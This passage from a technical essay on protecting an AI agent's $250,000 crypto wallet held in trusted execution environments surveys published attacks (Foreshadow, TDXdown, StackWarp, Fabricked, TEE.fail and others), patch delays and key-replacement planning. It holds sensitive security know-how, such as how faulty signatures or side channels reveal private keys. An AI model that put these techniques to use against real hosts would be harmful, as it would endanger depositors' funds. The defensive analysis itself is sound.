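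Proof of Cloud, an alliance of projects that use TEEs, does this job instead of the owner. It keeps a public register that links processors' hardware identifiers to data centers its members have checked. A key store can check the identifier from a quote against this register before it releases anything. The scheme is quicker to introduce because it doesn't need the cloud provider's cooperation, but the depositor has to trust whoever checked the data centers and whoever can add entries. Chuang and colleagues cite it as an example of the checks that several blockchain projects were putting in place.

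Data Center Execution Assurance is a research design that gets the evidence from a second chip. Many data-center servers have a Trusted Platform Module whose certificate leads back to the provider, or offer a virtual version of one. The confidential virtual machine presents its TDX quote with a signed statement from this module, and the verifier checks that both describe the same startup on the same server. Without this check, an attacker could pair a quote from a machine at home with a statement from a module rented in a real data center. A candidate implementation uses TDX on Google Cloud. Azure's virtual security chip already provides something similar, since its certificates lead to Microsoft.

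All three methods depend on an accurate link between the hardware identity and the place, and the endorsement has to cover who can reach the machine as well as its street address. Many data centers rent out space for customers' own servers. A developer who puts a server there may have a key to the rack and permission to open the case, and so could fit an interposer even if the register lists the correct building.

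It also has to cover the machine's past. Suppose an attacker buys a server, extracts its provisioning key in an afternoon and then sells the server to a respectable host. The host, unaware of this, adds the server to a register. The attacker can now forge quotes that trace back to a listed machine, and can do so from anywhere. A careful host would list only hardware that it bought from the manufacturer and has controlled ever since.

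### Insiders and court orders

A custody endorsement is good at excluding a dishonest developer or a stranger with a server at home, but it doesn't stop people who already work in the endorsed building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get the necessary access: data-center insiders, tampering during delivery or setup, and access compelled by law enforcement or a government. They present these as possibilities and don't describe any actual cases.

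Each route has been documented in other settings. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer data. NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and adding surveillance devices. In 2013, a US court ordered the email provider Lavabit to hand over the private keys that protected all its users' connections. None of these cases involved an interposer or a TEE.

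How such an attack would reach the wallet is partly conjecture. A technician with access to the right rack would have to find the right server among thousands, install the board without setting off an alarm and make the host's software do what the attack requires. In a large cloud, the technicians who can open a server may have no administrator access, so the theft might need two people. At a small hosting company, one employee may do both jobs.

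Whether a court could order a cloud company to fit an interposer is an open legal question, and the answer probably varies by country. A government would have little reason to try this for the wallet described here, because it could freeze the $250,000 more quickly by ordering the stablecoin's issuer to block the address. Compelled access is a more realistic worry for a TEE that protects private messages or medical records, where the authorities want the data itself.

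An endorsement may even help a government, because it identifies which company to order. Depositors can also use it to identify whom to sue, which gives some protection against insiders. A better technical defense is to split the key between hosts with different staff and, if government access is a concern, in different countries. An insider at one host would then get only part of the key.

### The price of an attack on the $250,000 wallet

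DDRop's parts cost $159, about 0.06% of the wallet's $250,000 balance, and $1,000 would be 0.4%. The $159 excludes research and assembly, but the team has released its designs and attack code, so later attackers can skip much of the research. They would still need a suitable server and someone with the skill to use the equipment. Those expenses could be many times the price of the parts and still be small compared with the balance.

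The spending contract reduces an attacker's reward more than anything else in the design. If the reviewer notices a theft and replaces the key after three days, the loss is $15,000. That would still cover the $1,000 of equipment for the attack, but it's a small reward for a data-center employee who risks prison, particularly if there's an accomplice to pay.

What matters more is whether the attacker has to get past anyone:

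- **A TDX signer in the developer's office.** The developer already has the server and can open it at any time. Depositors should treat the claim that no operator has a copy as unsupported, whatever the quote contains.
- **A TDX signer in a large cloud.** The thief needs an insider. This is a reasonable risk for $250,000 behind a $5,000 limit, provided that a custody endorsement shows that the machine really is there.
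- **The Nitro signer.** All four attacks were on Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and a stolen Intel key can't sign an AWS attestation document. An AWS insider might still be able to watch the memory bus, because the encryption on an M6i instance is of the same deterministic kind, but nobody outside AWS can rent the machine and open it.

The weak point in the running case is therefore the KMS. Its nodes run on TDX, and its root key may protect many wallets. If forty wallets of the same size shared it, a thief who stole it could get the keys to wallets holding $10 million, and the $5,000 limit would apply only to wallets with a spending contract. An insider might take a risk for $10 million that they wouldn't take for the contents of one wallet.

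Before depositing $20,000, the depositor should find out where the KMS nodes are and who can open them. A developer who hosts the nodes can extract the root key and calculate the wallet key, however carefully the Nitro signer was built. The KMS should admit only listed machines with a custody endorsement, and split the root key among nodes at separate hosting companies instead of giving each a full copy.

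## Attacks through the host's software and firmware

A custody endorsement helps show who can open a server's case, but not who controls its hypervisor. A developer who rents a whole server in a well-guarded data center can administer it remotely, and many published attacks on TEEs require only that level of control. When the operator is remote, these attacks matter more than interposers, which require physical access to the server.

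The attacks an operator can try depend on what they rent. An operator who rents one confidential virtual machine from a large cloud controls only what runs inside it, while the cloud's administrators control the hypervisor. On a bare-metal server, the operator usually controls the hypervisor too. A few attacks also need altered startup firmware, which hosting companies often don't let customers install.

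Chip makers can fix most of these flaws with an update, and the next quote shows whether the machine has it. But an update doesn't protect a key that someone has already copied. An attacker can also use the same software flaw on every machine of the same type. If all the KMS nodes in the running case use the same Intel processors, splitting the root key among several hosts gives less protection against a new TDX flaw than the number of hosts suggests.

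### What a host can learn from shared caches

A side channel leaks a secret through the way a program runs, such as its timing or its use of memory. The best-known one uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An enclave shares parts of the cache with the software around it, so the host can fill those parts with its own data, let the signer run, and then time how long the data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the signer used. The host learns only the addresses the signer used, not their contents, but it can still recover the signer's secret nonce if each piece of the nonce determines which table entry the signer looks up.

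Another program on the same chip can also try this attack, but its results are noisier. Wilke's *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025) explains that a malicious host has better tools. The host allocates the enclave's memory, so it can tell which four-kilobyte page the program is using. It also controls the hardware timer, so it can interrupt the program after every instruction (single-stepping). If it checks the cache between steps, it gets a detailed record of what the program did and in what order.

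### Speculative execution, from Foreshadow to Skyfall

To save time, processors start work on some instructions before checking whether the program may run them. They discard any forbidden results, but the work leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can measure. These traces can reveal another program's data, even if that program handles it carefully.

Foreshadow, published in 2018, read SGX enclave data from the fastest level of the cache, including the attestation key in Intel's quoting enclave. An attacker with that key could sign false quotes, seven years before TEE.fail achieved the same with an interposer. Intel's microcode update clears that level of the cache when an enclave stops running, and updated machines received new attestation keys.

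SGAxe (2020) extracted the quoting enclave's sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key that the enclave had saved to disk. The machine had every update Intel offered at the time, so a verifier would have accepted quotes forged with that key. Intel then released another microcode update.

In 2023, Daniel Moghimi of Google published Downfall. He found that an instruction for collecting scattered data could leak the contents of the processor's vector registers, which encryption software uses heavily. The leak could expose data inside SGX enclaves, and it affected Intel's server processors up to Ice Lake, the generation that brought SGX to mainstream servers. Intel's fix slowed some programs by as much as 50%.

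None of these three attacks affects the next generation of processors, which introduced TDX. But a new attack of this kind on AMD became public in November 2026. According to *SKYFALL*, AMD's processors predict which part of the cache holds data by comparing short hashes of addresses. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can make the processor briefly work with data from a protected virtual machine. The researchers used this to extract both state from SEV-SNP guests and decrypted microcode.

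The Hacker News reports that the Skyfall attack requires control of the hypervisor and that the researchers demonstrated it in a lab. AMD gives August 12 as the date of its microcode fix and planned to send server makers the matching platform firmware in November. Some host operators may therefore have learned how the attack works before they could install the complete fix.

### TDXdown and TDXRay

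Intel TDX has a built-in defense against single-stepping. When it detects suspiciously frequent interruptions, it switches to a mode in which the host can't stop the virtual machine after a predictable number of instructions. Wilke and his colleagues published two flaws in this defense in 2024, under the name TDXdown. The first let the host avoid detection and single-step the virtual machine again. The second, in the protective mode itself, let the host work out how many instructions the virtual machine had executed.

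Researchers used these flaws to recover cryptographic keys from two widely used libraries, wolfSSL and OpenSSL. The leak was in the code that generates the nonce for ECDSA, the signature method that Ethereum also uses. The number of instructions this code executed varied slightly with the nonce.

A single hint of this kind doesn't reveal a nonce, but an attacker who learns even a few bits of each nonce over many signatures can use known mathematical methods to find the private key. An agent that pays a few suppliers a day might take months to produce enough signatures. A developer with the agent key could speed this up by requesting thousands of tiny payments, which stay well under a $5,000 limit. MetaMask's suggested limit on how often the agent can sign therefore protects the key as well as the money.

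According to *TDXploit*, Intel improved its defense against single-stepping in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module and stopped all known attacks of this kind. *TDXploit* then presents an attack that gets around the new version. The attacker uses their own virtual machine to work out the defense's internal state and predict what it will do. The attack's single-stepping was more than 99.99% accurate, better than on a machine with no defense.

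*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines four new ways of observing a TDX machine into one tool, which records memory use in units of 64 bytes without any change to the software inside the machine. In one test, the researchers recovered a secret key from an old, table-based version of the AES cipher. In another, they used a single recording to reconstruct what users had typed to a language model. A program splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and the entries the program looked up revealed the words.

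TDXRay is therefore more of a threat to a whole agent in a TDX machine than to a small signer. A host that can read a trading agent's prompts might learn its next trade and buy first, without the wallet key. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to change current hardware in response. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), developers can prevent such leaks in their own software by following Intel's side-channel guidance. AMD reviewed the paper because similar methods might apply to its processors. In its own *TDXRay*, AMD classes all the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP protects against.

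Intel's advice is realistic for a signing library but much less so for a language model and the software around it. Hornetz and colleagues instead suggest changing the hardware so that the cache labels each entry with the encryption key it belongs to. The host's data and the guest's would then no longer push each other out of the cache, which would remove one of the timing signals. This change would require new processors.

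### Constant-time signing and its limits

A signer can avoid many of these leaks if its behavior doesn't depend on its secrets. When a simple program multiplies the curve point by the secret nonce *k*, it goes through the binary digits of *k*, doubling a running total for each digit and adding the point when the digit is 1. For *k* = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the program starts with the point itself for the leading 1 and then does this:

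double, add, double, double, add

Anyone who can tell an addition from a doubling can read the bits after the leading 1 as 1, 0, 1 and conclude that *k* is 13, which is enough to calculate the private key.

Constant-time code executes the same instructions and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. For example, it can do the addition every time and then use arithmetic to keep or discard the result. When it needs one table entry, it reads all of them. Bitcoin's developers wrote libsecp256k1, a constant-time library for the curve that Ethereum also uses. It can also mix random values into the calculation, which makes some other attacks harder. Both features make it a good choice for the wallet's signer.

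Such code is difficult to write, and Wilke notes that researchers have repeatedly found mistakes in it, especially when the attacker can single-step. A compiler can also turn branch-free arithmetic back into a branch, so depositors can't confirm from the source code alone that the signer is safe, and somebody has to test the compiled program. Developers can rewrite a small library this way but can't feasibly rewrite everything in a virtual machine, which is another reason to keep the key in a small signer.

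Constant-time code hides the pattern of memory use, so even a perfect implementation doesn't stop speculative attacks that read the data itself. It can also fail on SEV-SNP, where host software can read the encrypted memory but can't change it. The encryption is deterministic, so the host can see when a value repeats. Wilke and his colleagues used this to extract keys from well-regarded constant-time code. The attack is similar to watching the memory bus but needs no interposer. SGX and TDX don't let host software read the encrypted memory, and AMD's Zen 5 processors can also hide it if the host turns that feature on.

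Power consumption can leak secrets too, because a processor uses slightly different amounts of energy for different data. In the PowerHooK attack, researchers made an SEV-SNP machine repeat the same steps speculatively until the processor's built-in power readings revealed bytes of an AES key. AMD replied that the attack depends on those readings and that SEV-SNP can be configured to address this. The virtual machine's launch policy can require that the host has turned the readings off. The attestation report includes the policy, so a depositor can check for this requirement.

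### Making the processor miscalculate

Some attackers cause errors in an enclave's computation instead of observing it. In 2019, Plundervolt lowered an Intel processor's voltage from software until computations inside an SGX enclave occasionally gave wrong results, then used those results to recover RSA and AES keys. Memory encryption did not prevent this because the errors occurred in the processor itself. Intel released an update that locked the voltage control.

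In 2023, researchers at CISPA, a German information security research center, published CacheWarp, an attack on SEV-SNP. The host could make the processor discard recent writes, so a protected virtual machine continued with old values. According to The Hacker News, attackers could use it to break into a virtual machine and gain administrator rights. A discarded write could also reset the signer's daily total, as an interposer could. AMD released a microcode update for the affected third-generation EPYC processors.

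A host can also interfere with a virtual machine through its normal interfaces. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* covers Heckler and WeSee, in which a malicious hypervisor sends interrupts when the guest isn't prepared for them. The guest's interrupt-handling code then changes data or follows the wrong execution path. Heckler worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Linux's developers changed the guest kernel to resist these attacks, so a depositor has to check the kernel version in the build as well as the firmware version in the quote. The same checks are needed for BadAML.

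The CISPA group's StackWarp, from January 2026, affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. It lets a malicious host shift the stack pointer inside a protected virtual machine. This pointer holds the address where a program keeps its temporary values and its place in the code. The host shifts it through an undocumented control setting while running its own code on the other hardware thread of the same processor core. Without the host having to decrypt anything, the program then reads the wrong value or continues in the wrong place.

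*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, demonstrates four complete attacks: bypassing the password check in OpenSSH (a remote login program), bypassing the one in sudo (the command that grants administrator rights), running code in the guest's kernel, and recovering a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature.

A single bad signature is enough because of a common shortcut. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and a small number *e*. A correct signature *s* on a message *m* satisfies *s*ᵉ = *m* (mod *N*). To save time, most programs calculate the signature separately for *p* and for *q*, then combine the halves. If an error spoils only the half for *q*, the faulty signature *s*′ is still correct with respect to *p*, and anyone can calculate

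*p* = gcd( *s*′ᵉ − *m*, *N* )

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Take *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, so *N* = 55, with *e* = 3 and *m* = 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Suppose an error in the half for 11 turns the signature into 8. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5. The attacker has one of the secret primes and can work out the rest of the key.

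Ethereum uses ECDSA rather than RSA, so this calculation won't recover the $250,000 wallet's key, but ECDSA has a related weakness. Good libraries calculate *k* from the private key and the transaction. If a signer signs the same transaction twice and an error corrupts one of the signatures, both may depend on the same *k*, and together they can reveal the private key. The signer should therefore mix fresh random data into *k* and verify every signature before returning it.

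Those precautions help only against isolated errors. An attacker who can run code in the guest's kernel, as Zhang and colleagues did, can copy the key from memory.

According to The Hacker News, AMD rates StackWarp as medium severity, with a score of 4.6 out of 10, and released microcode updates in July and October 2025. CISPA describes the update as hot-loadable, meaning a host can install it without a restart. The researchers also recommend turning off hyperthreading, the feature that lets two programs share a core, for sensitive virtual machines. An SEV-SNP launch policy can forbid hyperthreading, and a depositor can check this in the attestation report too.

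### AMD's weak microcode signature check

AMD signs each microcode update so that its processors can reject updates from anyone else. The signature covers a hash of the update, so it is only as strong as the hash function. Google researchers found that AMD had used a function that is secure only if its key stays secret, but every chip contained the same key, which was an example key from a public standard. They could therefore write their own microcode with the same hash as one of AMD's updates, which made AMD's signature for that update valid for theirs.

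The attacker needs administrator rights on the host. As a demonstration, the Google team published a harmless update that made the random-number instruction RDRAND always return 4. Linux tests RDRAND at startup and would detect a number that never changes, but a malicious host could make RDRAND return varying numbers that the host can predict. This could make the keys in a confidential virtual machine guessable, and the measurements would not show it.

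AMD lists the flaw as CVE-2024-56161, scores it 7.2 and confirms that it affects SEV-SNP. AMD gave customers a fix in December 2024, before Google disclosed the flaw in February 2025. It later added its newest server processors, the EPYC 9005 series, to the list of affected products. The fix includes new SEV firmware, so a current attestation report shows whether a machine has it. If a wallet was created on an AMD machine before the fix, a depositor can't tell whether the randomness was genuine.

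### Fabricked and its successors

Inside an AMD server processor, a network called Infinity Fabric carries data between the cores, the memory and attached devices. The motherboard's startup firmware sets up part of the network's routing. AMD doesn't trust that firmware, so the security processor is supposed to check the setup before turning on SEV-SNP.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that the security processor's check didn't confirm that the firmware had locked the routing. With altered firmware and control of the hypervisor, they could divert the security processor's writes while it was preparing SEV-SNP's page-ownership table. The writes never reached the table, so it still held whatever the host had put there, but SEV-SNP started normally. The host could then change the table, and with it the access rules for protected memory.

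They used this access in two ways. In one test, they switched on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. The host could then read and change all the machine's memory, which would include a signer's key. As with DDRop, each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 runs, the attack needed 1.97 attempts on average and took 1.59 milliseconds, and the virtual machine couldn't detect the failed attempts.

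In the other test, Schlüter and colleagues started an altered program and replaced its measurement with that of an approved one. The security processor then signed a report containing the false measurement. They say this works every time, but don't give the number of trials. A KMS that accepted the report would release its keys to the altered program. The attack didn't extract AMD's attestation key, so it could produce such reports only on machines the attackers controlled.

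Fabricked requires control of the startup firmware but not physical access. Cloud companies restrict who can install firmware on their bare-metal servers, so the likely attacker is the host rather than a customer. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor on one motherboard and did not try the attack on a real cloud.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to "some Zen 5-based products", but also lists updates for two older generations. AMD released the server updates in November and December 2025 and published the flaw in April 2026. For each series, the advisory also gives the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept in an attestation report, such as 0x5 for the EPYC 9005.

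AMD scored Fabricked at only 5.9, partly because it counted no loss of confidentiality, even though the researchers could decrypt a virtual machine's memory. A verifier that ignores advisories below a set score could miss both Fabricked and StackWarp. A wallet is safer if its verifier requires every update that affects SEV-SNP.

The update didn't end attacks through the Infinity Fabric. In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, from the same ETH Zurich laboratory, made the security processor write values that the attacker had chosen. *Mior* (2026) describes another attack, which redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The device returns the answers needed to pass the startup checks, but the real memory protections are never set up. The host can then read and modify protected memory or forge attestation reports, using only software.

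The Hacker News reports that the Mior attack requires control of both the hypervisor and the startup firmware. AMD dates its SEV firmware fix August 12, 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. Until then, depositors have reason to be wary of a key store on an SEV-SNP machine if they don't trust its host.

### The TDX live-migration flaw

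Cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers to repair or update hardware without interrupting customers. Version 1.5 of the TDX module made this possible for confidential virtual machines and introduced support for nested virtual machines. The new features added 34,862 lines of code to software that every TDX user has to trust.

Google reviewed the TDX module's code with Intel in 2025. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report one serious flaw, CVE-2025-30513, and four lesser ones that could leak the module's own memory. The serious flaw was in how a destination server receives a migrating virtual machine. TDX checks that the arriving machine isn't in debug mode, but a malicious host could interrupt the transfer after that check, turn on debug mode and let the transfer continue. The host could then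 read everything in the virtual machine, including a wallet key.

Swidowski and colleagues describe a scenario in which the virtual machine's owner might have done everything right. The machine starts on an honest server, passes attestation and receives its secrets, and only then moves to a malicious server. A dishonest host could also use one server as both source and destination, begin a migration without completing it, and keep reading memory while the original machine ran normally.

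The flaw affects only virtual machines that permit migration. Until the fix is fully deployed, Google advises customers to check that migration is disabled. A KMS node should keep migration disabled permanently, because the service can instead start a replacement node and send it the key after a new attestation. Depositors can check the setting in the same part of the quote as the debug flag.

Intel (2026) scores the flaw 8.4 on the current scale and lists TDX module versions up to 1.5.20 and 2.0.12 as affected, depending on the processor. Customers received updates between September and December 2025, before the disclosure on February 10, 2026. Intel did not plan to start changing the TCB status of outdated machines until after that date, so for some months a vulnerable machine could still have passed the usual firmware check. Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used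 the flaws against Google's customers.

That review left out side channels, and Intel didn't provide the source code of MCHECK, the component that checks whether the startup firmware has configured the server correctly. In TDX, MCHECK performs the check that failed in Fabricked. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test MCHECK but gave up because there was too little documentation. The lack of a published attack like Fabricked on TDX is therefore only modest evidence that TDX resists such attacks.

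DDRop, Fabricked and the migration flaw work differently, but all three can let the host turn on debug mode, which the chip makers built for reading protected memory.

### Nitro's public record

No published attack has taken a key out of a Nitro enclave by breaking the isolation between the enclave and its parent instance. The design partly explains this. The developer administers the parent but not the hypervisor, so they can't single-step the signer, change the processor's voltage or alter the startup firmware. An enclave also gets whole processor cores, which rules out attacks from another thread on the same core. The parent may still share the last-level cache with the enclave, so the signer needs constant-time code on Nitro too.

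In 2025, researchers at VU Amsterdam combined the flaw behind Foreshadow with a second one and tried to read other customers' data on public clouds. On Google's cloud, they stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine. On AWS, they read some of the hypervisor's own data but no customer data, because the Nitro hypervisor removes its own access to most customer memory. The AWS test used ordinary virtual machines, not enclaves, but the same hypervisor isolates both.

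NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims, which mostly concern whether AWS staff can reach customer data. AWS commissioned the review, and NCC Group examined the architecture but did not try to extract a key from a running enclave. Trail of Bits' published advice on building and attesting enclaves covers mistakes that customers make. The machine-checked proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine is stronger evidence about the code it covers, but it doesn't cover the processor underneath.

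The short list of attacks on Nitro is weak evidence that it is secure, because outsiders can't act as the host. Schlüter and colleagues bought a motherboard and installed their own firmware on it, but nobody can buy a Nitro server, its hypervisor isn't open source, and only AWS has administrator access. Researchers can test what a customer could do, which is the most important threat to this wallet, but not what a dishonest AWS engineer could do. AWS can also fix hypervisor flaws without customers noticing, so outsiders don't know how many there have been.

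The M6i instance suggested for the signer uses Ice Lake processors, which Downfall affects. AWS announced in 2023 that its customers' data wasn't at risk and that they didn't need to act. That is plausible, since AWS controls the microcode and doesn't let customers share cores on these machines. But the attestation document has no field for the microcode version, so depositors have to trust AWS's statement.

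### Attacks and patches compared

In this table, a wallet key is "exposed" if an attacker could get secrets from the signer's memory or calculations, even if the researchers demonstrated the attack on another kind of key.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Key exposed | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (SGX, 2018) | Host software | Wallet and attestation keys | Microcode; fixed in later processors |
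| Plundervolt (SGX, 2019) | Host administrator | Wallet key | Update locks the voltage control |
| SGAxe (SGX, 2020) | Host software | Attestation key | Microcode |
| Downfall (SGX, 2023) | Software on the same core | Wallet key | Microcode; later server processors unaffected |
| CacheWarp (SEV-SNP, 2023) | Hypervisor | Wallet key | Microcode for third-generation EPYC |
| TDXdown (TDX, 2024) | Hypervisor | Wallet key, if the signing code leaks | Module 1.5.06, which TDXploit got around in 2025 |
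| AMD microcode signature flaw (SEV-SNP, 2025) | Host administrator | Wallet key | Microcode and SEV firmware |
| StackWarp (SEV-SNP, January 2026) | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Wallet key | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| TDX live migration (February 2026) | Hypervisor, if migration is allowed | Wallet key | Modules 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 onward, depending on the processor |
| TDXRay (TDX, 2026) | Hypervisor | Neither, if the signer is constant-time; prompts leak | No hardware fix; Intel leaves it to developers |
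| Fabricked (SEV-SNP, April 2026) | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Wallet key; false reports without the attestation key | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior (SEV-SNP, November 2026) | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Wallet key; false reports without the attestation key | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall (SEV-SNP, November 2026) | Hypervisor | Wallet key | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

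## Replacing the key when the platform is broken

After a chip maker fixes a flaw in a TEE, depositors in the $250,000 wallet can again trust new quotes from updated machines. The fix doesn't help if somebody has already copied the wallet key. Ethereum still accepts signatures made with the copy, and reading a key from memory usually leaves no trace.

The updated machine also keeps using the old key. An Intel moderator, replying to a forum question from Anand, explained that data sealed with the standard SGX functions can still be unsealed after a firmware update. This keeps wallets working through updates, but someone has to decide to replace the key.

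### How Intel restores trust in its quotes

Intel calls its process TCB recovery. It has four steps:

1. Intel publishes the flaw and the fix, often months after researchers first reported the problem.
2. Hosts install the fix. Some microcode loads while the server is running, but some comes only with new startup firmware from the server's manufacturer. A host can replace the TDX module without a restart if its hypervisor supports this.
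3. Intel issues new certificates. If the fix includes new microcode, the processor also derives a new provisioning key, so a thief with the old one can only forge quotes that show the old version.
4. Intel's list of TCB levels changes the status of machines without the fix, and verifiers start to reject them.

The second step can be slow. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined startup firmware updates from six computer and motherboard manufacturers after six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days to release updates for half its products, with times ranging from 25 days for HP to 125 for Lenovo. The 2022 survey included consumer machines, so a large cloud provider may well be faster today.

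The fourth step now takes even longer for verifiers that use Intel's default settings. The dates below come from Beekman (2025), *Act now*, and Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*.

| Flaws disclosed, early list available | Default list catches up |
|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Within about six weeks |
| March 12, 2024 | Up to six months later |
| November 12, 2024 | Twelve months later |
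| May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| February 10, 2026 (TDX only) | February 10, 2027 |

The last row includes the TDX live-migration flaw. A host that never installed the fix for it can therefore keep the status UpToDate on the default list for a year after the disclosure. Intel (2026) disclosed more high-severity flaws in the TDX module on August 11, 2026, when the default list still did not reflect the flaws disclosed in February.

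Beekman works for Fortanix, a confidential-computing company that raised this problem with Intel in 2024. He points out that Intel signs both lists, so the signature alone doesn't show which one a verifier has received. Intel has since published signed numbers for the lists, so a verifier can now require a recent one. Smart contracts need the same requirement. Automata documents an on-chain function that returns Intel's "standard" number, which is always at least twelve months behind.

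### After an attestation key leaks

TCB recovery doesn't work against the interposer attacks, because no update stops an attacker from extracting the new key the same way. Intel has to exclude the affected machines one at a time.

The TEE.fail researchers ran a bot that produced fake quotes signed with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to fetch a copy issued after November 9, 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. The sample checking tool supplied with the bot contained an old copy of the list, so it kept accepting the fakes. Any verifier that stores the list has this problem until it downloads a new copy.

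Intel could revoke this key because the researchers had shown publicly that they had it. A thief who used a stolen key just once, to join a KMS and collect its root key, might never give Intel a reason to revoke it.

The owner of a suspect machine can also reset its identity, using a factory-reset setting in the startup firmware. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that each processor has a permanent registration number, while the platform has an identity that the reset replaces. The owner then re-registers the platform with Intel, and the cloud company signs a new ownership endorsement. A verifier that requires a current endorsement will reject quotes forged under the old identity, but one that checks only Intel's certificates may keep accepting them until Intel revokes the old certificate.

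A reset can't change secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* makes this point about a weakness in some older processors that it describes as real but not exploitable. A reset also doesn't stop someone else from attacking the server with an interposer. For a wallet this size, replacing a suspect server with one from a known source is simpler than trying to find out whether the old one has been compromised.

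### SGX.fail and Secret Network's master secret

In 2022, van Schaik and colleagues tested how these delays affected Secret, the network for private smart contracts. Every node kept the same master secret, the consensus seed, in an SGX enclave. The network hadn't changed the seed since it launched smart contracts in September 2020.

The flaw they used, ÆPIC Leak, lets someone with control of the host read data from an enclave. Its discoverers told Intel in December 2021 and published it on August 9, 2022. Many people in Secret's community thought their network was safe because its documentation required nodes to use server hardware, which they believed the flaw didn't affect. The team bought an HPE server with a vulnerable Xeon processor and followed the ordinary instructions for joining. Proposing blocks required a deposit of about $35,100, but a node could hold the seed without proposing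 blocks, and for that it only had to pass attestation.

The server passed attestation because Intel still gave unpatched machines a trusted status two months after the flaw became public. The server's enclave received the seed and saved it to disk in encrypted form. The team extracted the encryption key while the enclave was reopening the file. To prove they had the main network's seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it. They say they then destroyed their copies.

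SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports that the researchers contacted Secret's developers on October 1. The developers stopped all new registrations on October 4, eight weeks after the flaw became public. Intel had planned to reject vulnerable machines by March 7, 2023. It brought the date forward to November 29, 2022, but some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January.

The freeze stopped new attackers from getting a copy of the seed, but anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine before October 4 could extract the seed from its disk years later, without contacting the network again. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of registered nodes were potentially vulnerable. That estimate leaves out vulnerable machines that received the seed privately from an existing node, because those transfers were not recorded on the blockchain.

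Under Secret's design, someone with the seed could read every private transaction since the chain began but couldn't take ordinary funds. If the seed had been the root key for a set of wallets, the same attack would have given the attacker the signing key for every wallet.

Van Schaik and colleagues also found that CyberLink knowingly accepted outdated machines. Its PowerDVD software uses SGX to protect the keys for high-definition discs, and few customers would install firmware updates to watch a film. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an old computer, ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX and received the disc keys from its server. Operators who let a KMS accept outdated nodes to stay online take the same risk with keys that control people's money.

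### What the networks changed in 2025

The WireTap team attacked test versions of Secret and three other networks in 2025. They joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and again received the seed. They recommended that networks stop giving trusted status to anyone who asks.

Secret was better prepared this time. Secret Network says that before the attack became public, it suspended new registrations, limited the network to a list of known nodes, and replaced the seed. It had no evidence of a theft, but replacing the seed was the right decision because a theft would leave little evidence. New nodes would later need a community vote, except those on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose own certificates show where they are.

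The other responses are less well documented. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists Phala, the storage network Crust and the privacy network IntegriTEE among the networks that "migrated or added allowlists", without saying which did what. BuilderNet already admitted only approved operators. The essay found no network that responded to the attacks by saying it would stay open to anyone with a valid quote. Marlin is a partial exception, since it describes open registration for operators on Nitro, where AWS's signature already identifies the host.

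Secret, Phala, Oasis and several other projects also launched Proof of Cloud, the register of machines in checked data centers. When the essay appeared, the checks relied on human witnesses and outsiders couldn't yet query the register. Secret's claim that physical attacks in a cloud data center are "effectively impossible" is too strong, because people who work there could attack the machines.

Requiring operators to be approved makes it harder to join with a forged quote, but depositors then have to trust whoever approves them. This is a real drawback for open networks, but a much smaller one for an agent's wallet, because its depositors already needed to know who ran the KMS nodes.

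### One root secret or separate keys

If forty wallets like this one share a KMS root key, and each has a spending contract, a thief with the root key can take $200,000 a day. If each wallet had its own independent key, the same effort would get the thief one key and $5,000 a day.

Recovery is also harder with a shared root. Secret could replace its seed and protect future messages, but replacing a KMS root doesn't cancel the keys derived from the old one. Ethereum still accepts signatures from those keys, so all forty wallets have to change keys at the same time, and the thief can focus on the wallets that are slowest to change.

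The drawback of separate keys is that each needs its own backup and recovery rule, and a mistake in any of them can make a wallet inaccessible. A reasonable compromise for this wallet is a KMS root that no other wallet uses. Splitting the signing key across machines with chips from different makers adds further protection, since a flaw in one maker's chips would expose only part of the key.

### Replacing the key in the $250,000 wallet

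Suppose Intel announces a flaw that lets a host read the memory of the TDX machines in the wallet's KMS. The wallet's money is in a spending contract that accepts payments from one attested key and pays depositors back on request. The replacement would go like this:

1. **Detect.** The reviewer's software checks Intel's early list and revocation lists every day. It also compares each payment from the contract with the signer's records, because a payment that the signer didn't record probably means someone else has the key. The announcement alone is enough reason to start, since a careful thief may not have used the key yet.
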